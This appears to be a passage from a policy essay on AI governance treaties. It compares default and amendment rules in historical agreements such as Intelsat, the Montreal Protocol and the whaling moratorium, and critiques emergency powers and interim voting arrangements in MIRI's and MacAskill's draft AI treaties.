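| Rule | Votes needed for a change | If nobody acts | Review | Is loosening harder than tightening? |
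|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol adjustments | Two-thirds, as a last resort | The limits stay | At least every four years | Not in the text |
| Whaling moratorium | Three-quarters | The catch limit stays at zero | By 1990 | No |
| Antarctic Treaty | Unanimity, or a majority at a review conference and then ratification by all consultative parties | The treaty continues | On request since 1991 | No |
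| Antarctic mining ban | Unanimity until 2048, then the conference procedure | The ban stays | On request from 2048 | Yes, because mining rules must be in force first |
| Smallpox samples | Consensus in practice | The samples stay | No fixed date since 2002 | Destroying the samples takes a decision and keeping them takes none |

Only the mining ban has different requirements for tightening and loosening. In the other cases, the outcome depended mostly on the default, meaning what happens if no one acts. This suggests that a drafter who can win only one concession should ask for a favorable default.

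### The thirty-day change in MIRI's draft

MIRI's draft treaty lets the Director-General, who heads the technical body, act immediately if inaction would pose a security risk. The Director-General may change the training limits, the size at which members must declare a chip cluster, or the boundaries of forbidden research. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council, where the United States and China each have a veto, approves it.

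This text does not limit the power to tightening. Scher and colleagues seem to have had tightening in mind, because their commentary describes the agreement as resistant to pressure to relax its limits, since that takes consensus. But a Director-General could raise the limit for thirty days after deciding that members urgently needed a stronger model to defend against a cyberattack. By the formula used earlier for breakout times, 100,000 chips perform about 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in thirty days, or 260 times the draft's limit. The old limit would return when the change lapsed, but a model trained in the meantime would still exist.

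The draft's on-site inspectors reduce this danger, because inspectors from either country could still refuse to approve the run. The research restrictions have no such safeguard. If the Director-General relaxed them for thirty days, researchers could publish a more efficient training method, and nobody could take it back.

The thirty-day limit also causes trouble when the Director-General tightens a rule. Suppose the Director-General learns of such a method and lowers the compute limit from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP on 1 March. If one of the two governments withholds its approval, the compute limit returns to 10²⁴ on 31 March, even if the other government and the treaty's technical staff think that is dangerous. The technical body can also pause a run, or a class of runs, if monitoring finds worrying abilities, until it judges them safe, but either government could veto that order too.

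Two sentences would fix most of this: "The Director-General may use this power only to lower a training limit, reduce the size of cluster that members need not declare, or extend the research restrictions. The change remains in force until the Executive Council ends it by consensus." The first should be uncontroversial. The second would let one official impose a limit that a single government could then keep in place indefinitely by blocking consensus, and Washington and Beijing might accept only a longer fixed term, such as 180 days.

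US law lets the Department of Energy tighten efficiency standards for household appliances but explicitly forbids it to weaken them. The Paris Agreement on climate change is vaguer. It lets a country adjust its pledge at any time "with a view to enhancing its level of ambition", and in 2017 lawyers disagreed over whether that ruled out a weaker pledge. Drafters who want to prohibit loosening should do so explicitly.

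### A clause for the five-year ban

An asymmetric version of the invented five-year ban could replace its expiry on 31 December 2031 with these four paragraphs.

1. The ban stays in force until the legislature ends it under paragraph 4.
2. If the regulator has evidence that somebody may be close to training a banned model, it may at once tighten the technical limits, or order people to stop training, copying, using or publishing a particular model. It may not relax any limit under this paragraph.
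3. An independent panel must confirm or cancel each order within 45 days. If it does neither, the order stands, and anyone it affects may ask a court to require a decision within 14 days. If the panel cancels an order, the government pays the direct costs of the delay.
4. The legislature must vote every December on whether to relax or end the ban. A change takes effect if a majority approves it in two successive years.

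Paragraph 4 would need constitutional protection, because in an ordinary statute it would not bind a later legislature. Paragraphs 1 to 3 would work in an ordinary statute, since they set a default and limit a regulator.

Suppose that in March 2029 a developer reports that a model in training has scored surprisingly well on a test of research skill, and the regulator orders the run stopped that day. Thirty days later, a panel finds that the test questions had leaked into the training data and cancels the order. If the run used 100,000 chips that rent for $2 an hour each, the idle time cost $144 million, which the government has to pay. The stop was expensive, but the developer can resume the run where it left off. The bill might make the regulator too timid next time, so it should not come out of the regulator's own budget.

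Suppose that in October 2031 a developer discovers that a model it trained lawfully is close to crossing the threshold, because some cheap further training would let it do most of a research team's work. The legislature is deadlocked over another issue, so the original ban would lapse in January and the developer could then do that training. Under the clause, the regulator forbids further training and copying in October, its order stands even if the panel is slow, and the ban continues in January without a vote. With a thirty-day limit like the one in MIRI's draft, an order made on 15 October would end in mid-November. The clause lets the regulator act sooner once it knows about the model, but it does nothing if the regulator finds out only after someone has stolen or published the model.

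**A needless ban.** In mid-2028 researchers show convincingly that people can control models of this kind. The legislature votes to end the ban that December and again in December 2029, so the ban ends two years before its original expiry date. If the discovery had come in January 2031, the votes would have been in December 2031 and December 2032, and the ban would have ended a year later than under the original law. If the forbidden AI would have prevented one death in ten, as in the earlier example, about six million people would die because of the delay. The clause is worth having only if the chance and size of a disaster justify that risk, and the condition on L and D above is one way to check this.

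### What could go wrong

Emergency powers tend to last longer than the emergencies they were meant for. Under a 1976 American law, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. Jimmy Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, and every president since has renewed it. The yearly deadline is a poor check because the person who holds the power also decides whether to keep it. Congress can vote to end an emergency, but since a 1983 Supreme Court ruling the president has been able to veto that decision. Donald Trump did so in 2019, when Congress voted to end an emergency at the Mexican border.

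Under the model clause, a panel that did not issue the order decides whether to confirm it. But a government hostile to a company could fill the panel with people who confirm every order, and if the panel does not act, the order stays in place until a court intervenes. Restricting the power to models and technical limits reduces the damage, since the regulator could not use it to search homes or silence critics. Some risk of abuse remains, and a drafter who thinks it is greater than the risk of a lapse should prefer an order that expires.

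The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that American government grew in each national crisis and never shrank all the way back. A rule that is easier to tighten than to loosen would produce that pattern by design. Suppose that each year the regulator has a 30 per cent chance of halving a compute limit and the legislature has a 10 per cent chance of doubling it. Over ten years, halvings will outnumber doublings by two on average, so the limit will fall to about a quarter of its original level, even if the danger has not changed.

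Part of the tightening of compute limits only offsets gains in training efficiency. If efficiency doubles every eight months, a limit has to fall by a factor of 100 in about four and a half years to keep forbidding the same capability. This does not explain the tightening of rules on research, reporting and licensing. The remedy is to apply the rule that makes tightening easier than loosening only to the irreversible act, and to let the surrounding rules expire unless the legislature renews them, because a lapsed reporting duty loses only some months of reports.

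Whaling is the best example of deadlock over a ban that it may be right to lift. Opponents had a fair reason to insist on inspections before any hunting resumed, because Soviet fleets had killed well over 100,000 whales without reporting them. But thirteen years of negotiation produced no inspection scheme, and countries that opposed all whaling had no reason to help finish one. The Antarctic mining ban cannot be lifted until mining rules are in force, and that condition could be blocked in the same way. The model clause therefore requires only two simple majorities and sets no condition that a minority could block. A legislature that wants a licensing system ready before it lifts the ban can tell the regulator to write one now.

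A treaty can also make its limits easier to loosen over time, as the Antarctic protocol does slightly in 2048. An AI treaty might require consensus to loosen a limit for the first ten years and a three-quarters majority afterwards. Developers could prepare for that date, but it would not free them to act as an expiry would, because governments would still have to vote to loosen the limit.

Members who can't loosen a rule may leave. Canada left the Whaling Commission after the 1982 vote, and Japan left after the 2018 vote, having threatened for decades to do so. Japan's exit did surprisingly little harm because Japan gave up hunting in the Antarctic, hunted only in its own waters and promised to set quotas by the Commission's own method. An AI treaty could not count on such restraint. A higher bar for loosening the treaty makes people safer only if it reduces the chance that members loosen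 it wrongly by more than it raises the chance that a capable member leaves and trains the forbidden model.

No country has left the Montreal Protocol, even though adjustments bind members that vote against them. Members benefit more from staying, because the treaty restricts trade in the chemicals with outsiders and pays developing countries to switch to substitutes. MIRI's draft creates a similar incentive by letting only members own large chip clusters. It also lets the technical body authorise particular training runs above the limit, such as those for medical technology or self-driving vehicles, unless the American or Chinese government vetoes them. A member frustrated by the limit could then get the run it most wanted without raising the limit for everyone. This would be much less risky for the other members than a general relaxation, even one lasting thirty days, because they would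 be judging a single project after inspectors had examined its code and data.

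## Interim agreements that postpone the permanent settlement

Governments that cannot yet agree on permanent terms can sign an *interim agreement*, which commits them to negotiate a lasting one by a set date or event. This lets them start work at once while each side hopes for better terms later. The terms each side gets depend on who is stronger when the talks take place and on what happens if the talks fail.

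### How Intelsat renegotiated

In the early 1960s the United States led the world in communications satellites. In 1962 Congress created a private company, Comsat, to build a global system with other countries. In 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat to own the system, with Comsat as its manager. The founders reached agreement this quickly partly by postponing the hardest questions. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), all sides expected the American lead to shrink. The Europeans accepted poor terms in return for a promise of new talks, and the Americans got control of the early decisions they cared about most, such as which type of satellite to build.

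The 1964 *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1966) gave Comsat 61 per cent of the votes. Fourteen kinds of decision needed at least 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member held, so Comsat could block any of them but needed some European support to pass one. If members had not agreed within 60 days on certain urgent matters, such as a launch, the margin fell to 8.5 points, which Comsat could reach without Europe because Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly that share. Newcomers could take at most 17 per cent of the votes, so Comsat's share could not fall below about 50.6 per cent (61 × 0.83).

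The agreement required a report on permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969 and a conference within three months of it. Members were to aim to have a permanent agreement in force by 1 January 1970. The agreement also set some principles for the permanent organisation, which had, for example, to protect existing investments and give every party a chance to help decide policy. But the interim terms would stay in force until permanent ones replaced them, so delay kept the United States in charge.

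In October 1967 the United States proposed capping any member's vote at 50 per cent and keeping a single manager, according to *Intelsat Documents and Position Papers, 1967-1969*. Abbott Washburn, who helped lead the American delegation, told COMSAT History that the central issue was how far to internationalise an organisation that had been "very much a creature of the United States". Japan and Australia offered a package of solutions that brought a breakthrough in May 1970.

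The permanent agreement took effect on 12 February 1973, three years late. The *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1981) barred any governor on the board from casting more than 40 per cent of the votes. A substantive decision needed either two-thirds of the votes, from at least four governors, or the support of all but three governors, regardless of their voting shares. The United States could deny a proposal two-thirds of the votes on its own, but it needed three other governors on its side to block the second route. Comsat also lost its role as manager, after a transition that lasted until 1979.

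The United States gave up control that it could lawfully have kept. To take effect, the permanent agreement needed the approval of members holding two-thirds of the interim votes, which the other members could not reach without Comsat. Washington agreed partly because it wanted goodwill in the Cold War and partly because a global system needed ground stations in other countries. The threat of competition probably helped too. Lipscy's *Renegotiating the World Order* finds that competition between international institutions explains how willing they are to change fundamentally.

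The Americans also kept some influence after giving up votes, because Europe had no satellite launcher of its own until 1979. The U.S. State Department held that anyone who wanted a regional satellite system had to persuade two-thirds of Intelsat's assembly that the system would not do Intelsat significant economic harm. It recognised that this reading limited a 1970 American offer to launch European satellites.

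### A treaty for building AGI

William MacAskill's January 2026 draft treaty for an international project to build AGI copies Intelsat's design. It is the appendix to Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a rough note whose details MacAskill expects to be wrong. The founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI, and members would need the project's approval to train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP. MacAskill wants the project to have a monopoly, at least for a time, so that it could slow down at dangerous moments. He also wants to stop any single country from controlling superintelligence.

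The treaty is explicitly interim. Members must make "definitive arrangements" within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes sooner. Until then, equity determines votes. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15 per cent. Another 10 per cent would go to countries in good standing, meaning those that have not trained forbidden models or attacked members. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23 per cent in stages, but companies would have no votes.

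The United States could make ordinary decisions alone, but major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes. Major decisions would include choosing the company that builds AGI, setting limits on the values and rules the AI follows, deploying a model, releasing its weights, and enforcing or amending the treaty.

| Arrangement | US share of votes | What an important decision needs | Could the United States block it alone? |
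|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat, 1964 | 61% at the start | 12.5 points more than the largest member holds | Yes |
| US proposal, 1967 | At most 50% | Two-thirds | Yes, with more than a third of the votes |
| Intelsat, 1973 | At most 40% | Two-thirds, or all governors but three | No |
| MacAskill's draft, 2026 | 52% | Two-thirds | Yes |

The United States and the other eight founders together would have 67 per cent, just enough for a major decision. But the draft does not settle how to count unsold or company-owned shares. If they don't count, the United States would hold 52 of 77 points, or 67.5 per cent, before any of the 23 per cent is sold, and could amend the treaty or publish a model's weights without anyone else's consent. The same would be true later if companies bought nearly all of the shares on sale. MacAskill's note also requires two-thirds of the founders to agree to major decisions,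 which would close this gap, but the treaty text leaves that condition out.

The five-year clock has a similar weakness. The draft defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise, and an expert committee would decide, if necessary, when that has happened. Appointing the committee is not on the list of major decisions, so the United States could presumably choose its members and, through them, decide when the clock starts.

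If AGI arrived in 2030, the permanent settlement would be due by 2035. In the economic model of AI research discussed earlier, AI took 18 months to go from automating coding to beating the top human experts in every science. The project aims to build superintelligence eventually, so members could still be negotiating the project's permanent constitution after superintelligence had been built. By then they would have decided what the AI is trained to value, and perhaps released some weights. Intelsat's early choices were easier to revise because satellites wear out, and its members could replace them with a different type.

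The draft also has no fallback if the deadline passes without agreement. Members might treat the interim terms as still in force, as Intelsat's were, which would leave the United States with 52 per cent of the votes. Or they might treat the treaty as over, which would end the ban on training outside the project while half of the project's computers were in the United States. Either reading would favour the strongest member. A court could not supply the missing settlement either, because a duty to negotiate does not imply a duty to agree, as the Permanent Court of International Justice held in 1931 in a dispute over a railway between Lithuania and Poland.

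### Negotiating after falling behind

Intelsat's promise of new talks was valuable to the Europeans because they expected to be stronger by 1969. America's partners in an AGI project might be weaker by the time new talks began. The United States now depends on Dutch chipmaking machines, Taiwanese chip factories and foreign researchers. Forethought points out that some of this dependence could end once the United States owns enough chips to develop AGI. Foreign researchers would also matter less if AI did the research. The partners could still refuse to sign a bad permanent agreement, but refusing would put little pressure on Washington if the interim terms suited it.

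Forethought also notes that a United States that expected its dominance to grow might be less willing to promise new talks. But it might instead promise them readily because it expected to lose little by doing so.

MacAskill's note proposes physical measures to preserve the weaker members' bargaining power. Founders would host half the project's data centres outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down. If it proved technically feasible, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, and nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. Of these measures, only the location of the data centres appears in the treaty text.

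These are the most useful parts of the proposal, because they would leave a country that had fallen behind with something the leader still needed. But a computer normally has to decrypt a model to run it, so splitting the weights protects stored copies better than copies in use. A government that copied the weights once from a data centre on its own territory would no longer need its partners' consent. The switches also work only until somebody finds a way to disable them.

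The monopoly could also make the project harder to reform. If competition makes institutions readier to change, as Lipscy finds, forbidding members to build a rival removes one of the pressures that helped to reform Intelsat. Members would need the power to change the project from inside, and the American veto over amendments limits that power.

### Bargains that exist only beforehand

Postponing the settlement assumes that people will negotiate better when they know more. But Forethought argues, in the March 2026 essay discussed under entrenchment, that some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. In its example, two powers each have even odds of ending up with 10,000 units of resources or 1, so both should prefer an equal split.

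Forethought measures each power's satisfaction by the base-10 logarithm of its units, which is 4 for the winner and 0 for the loser. With a chance p of winning, the gamble gives an average satisfaction of 4p, the same as a guaranteed

10^(4p) units

At even odds this is 10², the 100 units given earlier, so either power would accept a guarantee of slightly more than 100 units and leave the rest to the other. The *surplus* from a deal is what remains after each side has received its minimum, here 10,000 − 100 − 100 = 9,800 units.

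The surplus shrinks as the odds become more uneven. The table shows what two initially equal powers would lose by waiting to negotiate until one has moved ahead. The calculation assumes that they would then divide the surplus equally and that neither knows today which will be ahead.

| Odds when they negotiate | Surplus | What the weaker side gets | What the later deal is worth to each side today |
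|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 9,800 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 90–10 | 6,020 | 3,010 | 4,590 |
| 95–5 | 3,690 | 1,850 | 3,880 |
| 99–1 | 880 | 440 | 2,050 |
| One side has already won | 0 | 1 | 100 |

A late deal is far better than none, provided the powers reach it before the contest ends. Forethought shows that the surplus from a deal is expected to shrink with delay, whatever the starting odds. The leader has some reason to hold out as its position improves, but delay destroys part of the surplus, so the weaker side can offer it a bigger share now and leave both better off.

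The result depends heavily on the logarithm. A government that valued its last unit as much as its first would consider the gamble worth 5,000.5 units, so it would have no reason to accept 5,000. A ruler who wants supremacy for its own sake might prefer the gamble even at poor odds. The example also assumes that the two powers agree on the odds. If each thought it had a 95 per cent chance of winning, each would demand more than 6,300 units, and no division of 10,000 could satisfy both.

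Even if the sides agree on the odds, a deal is harder to keep than to make. Once one side is sure of winning, it can ignore the penalties that usually enforce treaties, because sanctions and a damaged reputation matter little to a country that controls nearly everything.

The argument for settling early applies to the division of power, which people can bargain over fairly while they are uncertain who will come out ahead. Safety tests, compute limits and the rules for particular uses of AI should improve as people learn more, so an interim agreement can leave them open. Intelsat's founders made a modest start on separating early decisions from later ones in 1964, when they fixed a few principles and postponed the voting shares. For AGI, though, the voting shares are the part most worth settling early.

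### The race before renegotiation

Forethought also considers a compromise in which the powers renegotiate in stages. The first agreement might cover only resources likely to be useful within 20 years and commit the powers to negotiate over later ones near the end of that period. This limits the damage from a bad bargain. Governments may not know how their own values will change, particularly if their leaders rely on advice from AI systems they do not fully understand. Forethought suggests that the Antarctic Treaty's provision for review after thirty years may have made the treaty possible.

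However, if one side is stronger when a fixed-term agreement expires, the next agreement will reflect that. Because both sides know this, each has a reason to race for a strong position, and the race may destroy the agreement before it expires.

Some invented figures show how the race could start. Suppose keeping the agreement is worth 10 a year to each government, while breaking it and racing brings a one-time gain of 50. Each government values a benefit next year at 95 per cent of the same benefit now. If the agreement has no end date, future cooperation is worth 190, so neither government races. With six years left, it is worth just over 50, but with five years left it is worth only 43, so racing becomes the better choice.

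A 20-year agreement would therefore restrain these governments for about 14 years. It might restrain them for less time, because a government that expects a race in year 14 will start preparing before then. A five-year agreement would not restrain them at all. MacAskill's treaty allows at most five years between AGI and the permanent settlement, although members would have cooperated for some time before then and might have built some trust.

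In practice, governments do not always race before an agreement expires. The United States and Russia stayed at or close to New START's limits on deployed warheads until the treaty expired, probably because a few hundred extra warheads would not have given either side a decisive advantage. The danger of a race is greatest when a short lead could be decisive, as many people expect with AGI.

One remedy is to keep the end of the agreement far away, for example with a ten-year agreement that extends itself by one year every January unless a member objects. On the figures above, no member would want to race while ten years remained, and an objection would give the others several years' warning before racing became worthwhile. Like the notice periods in arms treaties, this helps only if members can detect a secret breach.

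### Caps and voiding rules

Forethought proposes safeguards against a different danger, that of people signing away too much before they understand what they are giving up. In the 1990s, for example, the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people sold theirs almost at once for trivial sums, and a few insiders became very rich. Forethought's proposals are mostly meant for private deals, but they could also apply to treaties.

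A cap would limit how much anyone can stake, perhaps to 10 per cent of their eventual claim on future resources. In the two-power example, the winner would then give the loser 1,000 of its 10,000 units, leaving them with 9,000 and 1,001 respectively. At even odds, this is worth about 3,000 units to each side, compared with 100 with no deal and 5,000 if they split everything equally. A cap therefore preserves much of the benefit, because the first units a loser receives matter most.

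A capped deal is also easier to reach late. A leader would accept an equal split only if its chance of winning were below about 92 per cent, but it would agree to hand over a tenth if its chance were as high as about 98 per cent. It would also gain less by breaking its promise after winning, 1,000 units instead of 5,000, though it could still break it.

A voiding rule would cancel a deal if it later became clear that one side had seriously misjudged the terms, given what it could have known when it signed. Courts already cancel some contracts made under duress or by mistake. Forethought suggests the parties might let a future AI model, agreed on in advance, decide whether a deal was badly conceived.

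Letting a party cancel a treaty because it misjudged the terms would be risky between great powers. The side that had pulled ahead would have the strongest reason to claim such a mistake, since cancellation would free it to take everything. A safer version would let only the weaker side ask for cancellation, or replace the cancelled terms with an equal split. Neither safeguard prevents a race before renegotiation, although a cap makes the race less valuable if it also limits what the new talks can change.

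### Surviving the crossing

According to Forethought, great powers can cooperate without a higher authority to enforce it only if each side can observe the other's resources and capabilities, their growth stays balanced enough that no single breach is decisive, and both care enough about future cooperation. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty helped meet the second condition by limiting defences, which kept the United States and the Soviet Union vulnerable to each other's missiles and gave neither much to gain from striking first.

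For an AGI project, balance means that several members must keep the power to stop it throughout the interim period. The shutdown switches and the divided weights therefore belong in the treaty text, and members should test them regularly. The interim rules should also restrict decisions that no later agreement could reverse, such as releasing a model's weights. The draft requires the same two-thirds majority for a release as for deploying the model on the project's own servers. Members could instead forbid any release until the permanent agreement is in force, unless every founder consents.

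Inspection has to improve during the interim period to stay as effective. In the earlier calculation of breakout times, a state could safely keep about 48,000 AI chips outside other states' control now, but only about 260 after five years of efficiency gains. An inspection system that was adequate when members signed could therefore be far too weak by the time of the permanent talks. Forethought suggests that governments might also install AI systems that enforce an agreement even against the government that built them, but other governments would still have to verify what those systems would do.

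The default also needs to give the strongest member a reason to settle. If members miss the deadline, the treaty could let the project continue but cap each country's share of the votes at 40 per cent and give any excess to the others, as in Intelsat's permanent agreement. The United States could still block major decisions, but it could no longer make ordinary ones alone. Stopping all new training at the deadline would put more pressure on Washington, but it would also let weaker members hold out for better terms while rivals outside the project caught up.

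The drafters should also define exactly when the permanent agreement replaces the interim one and what happens to members that do not join it. COMSAT (1969) noted in a draft for the American delegation that Intelsat's interim agreements had settled neither point. The draft is dated the day before the first conference on replacing those agreements opened.

Washington may refuse a 40 per cent cap, since it would have more to lose than in 1964. It would give up less by guaranteeing its partners a tenth of whatever the project earns or controls, however the permanent talks turn out. The partners could ask for that guarantee first, while they still make the machines and chips that the project needs.
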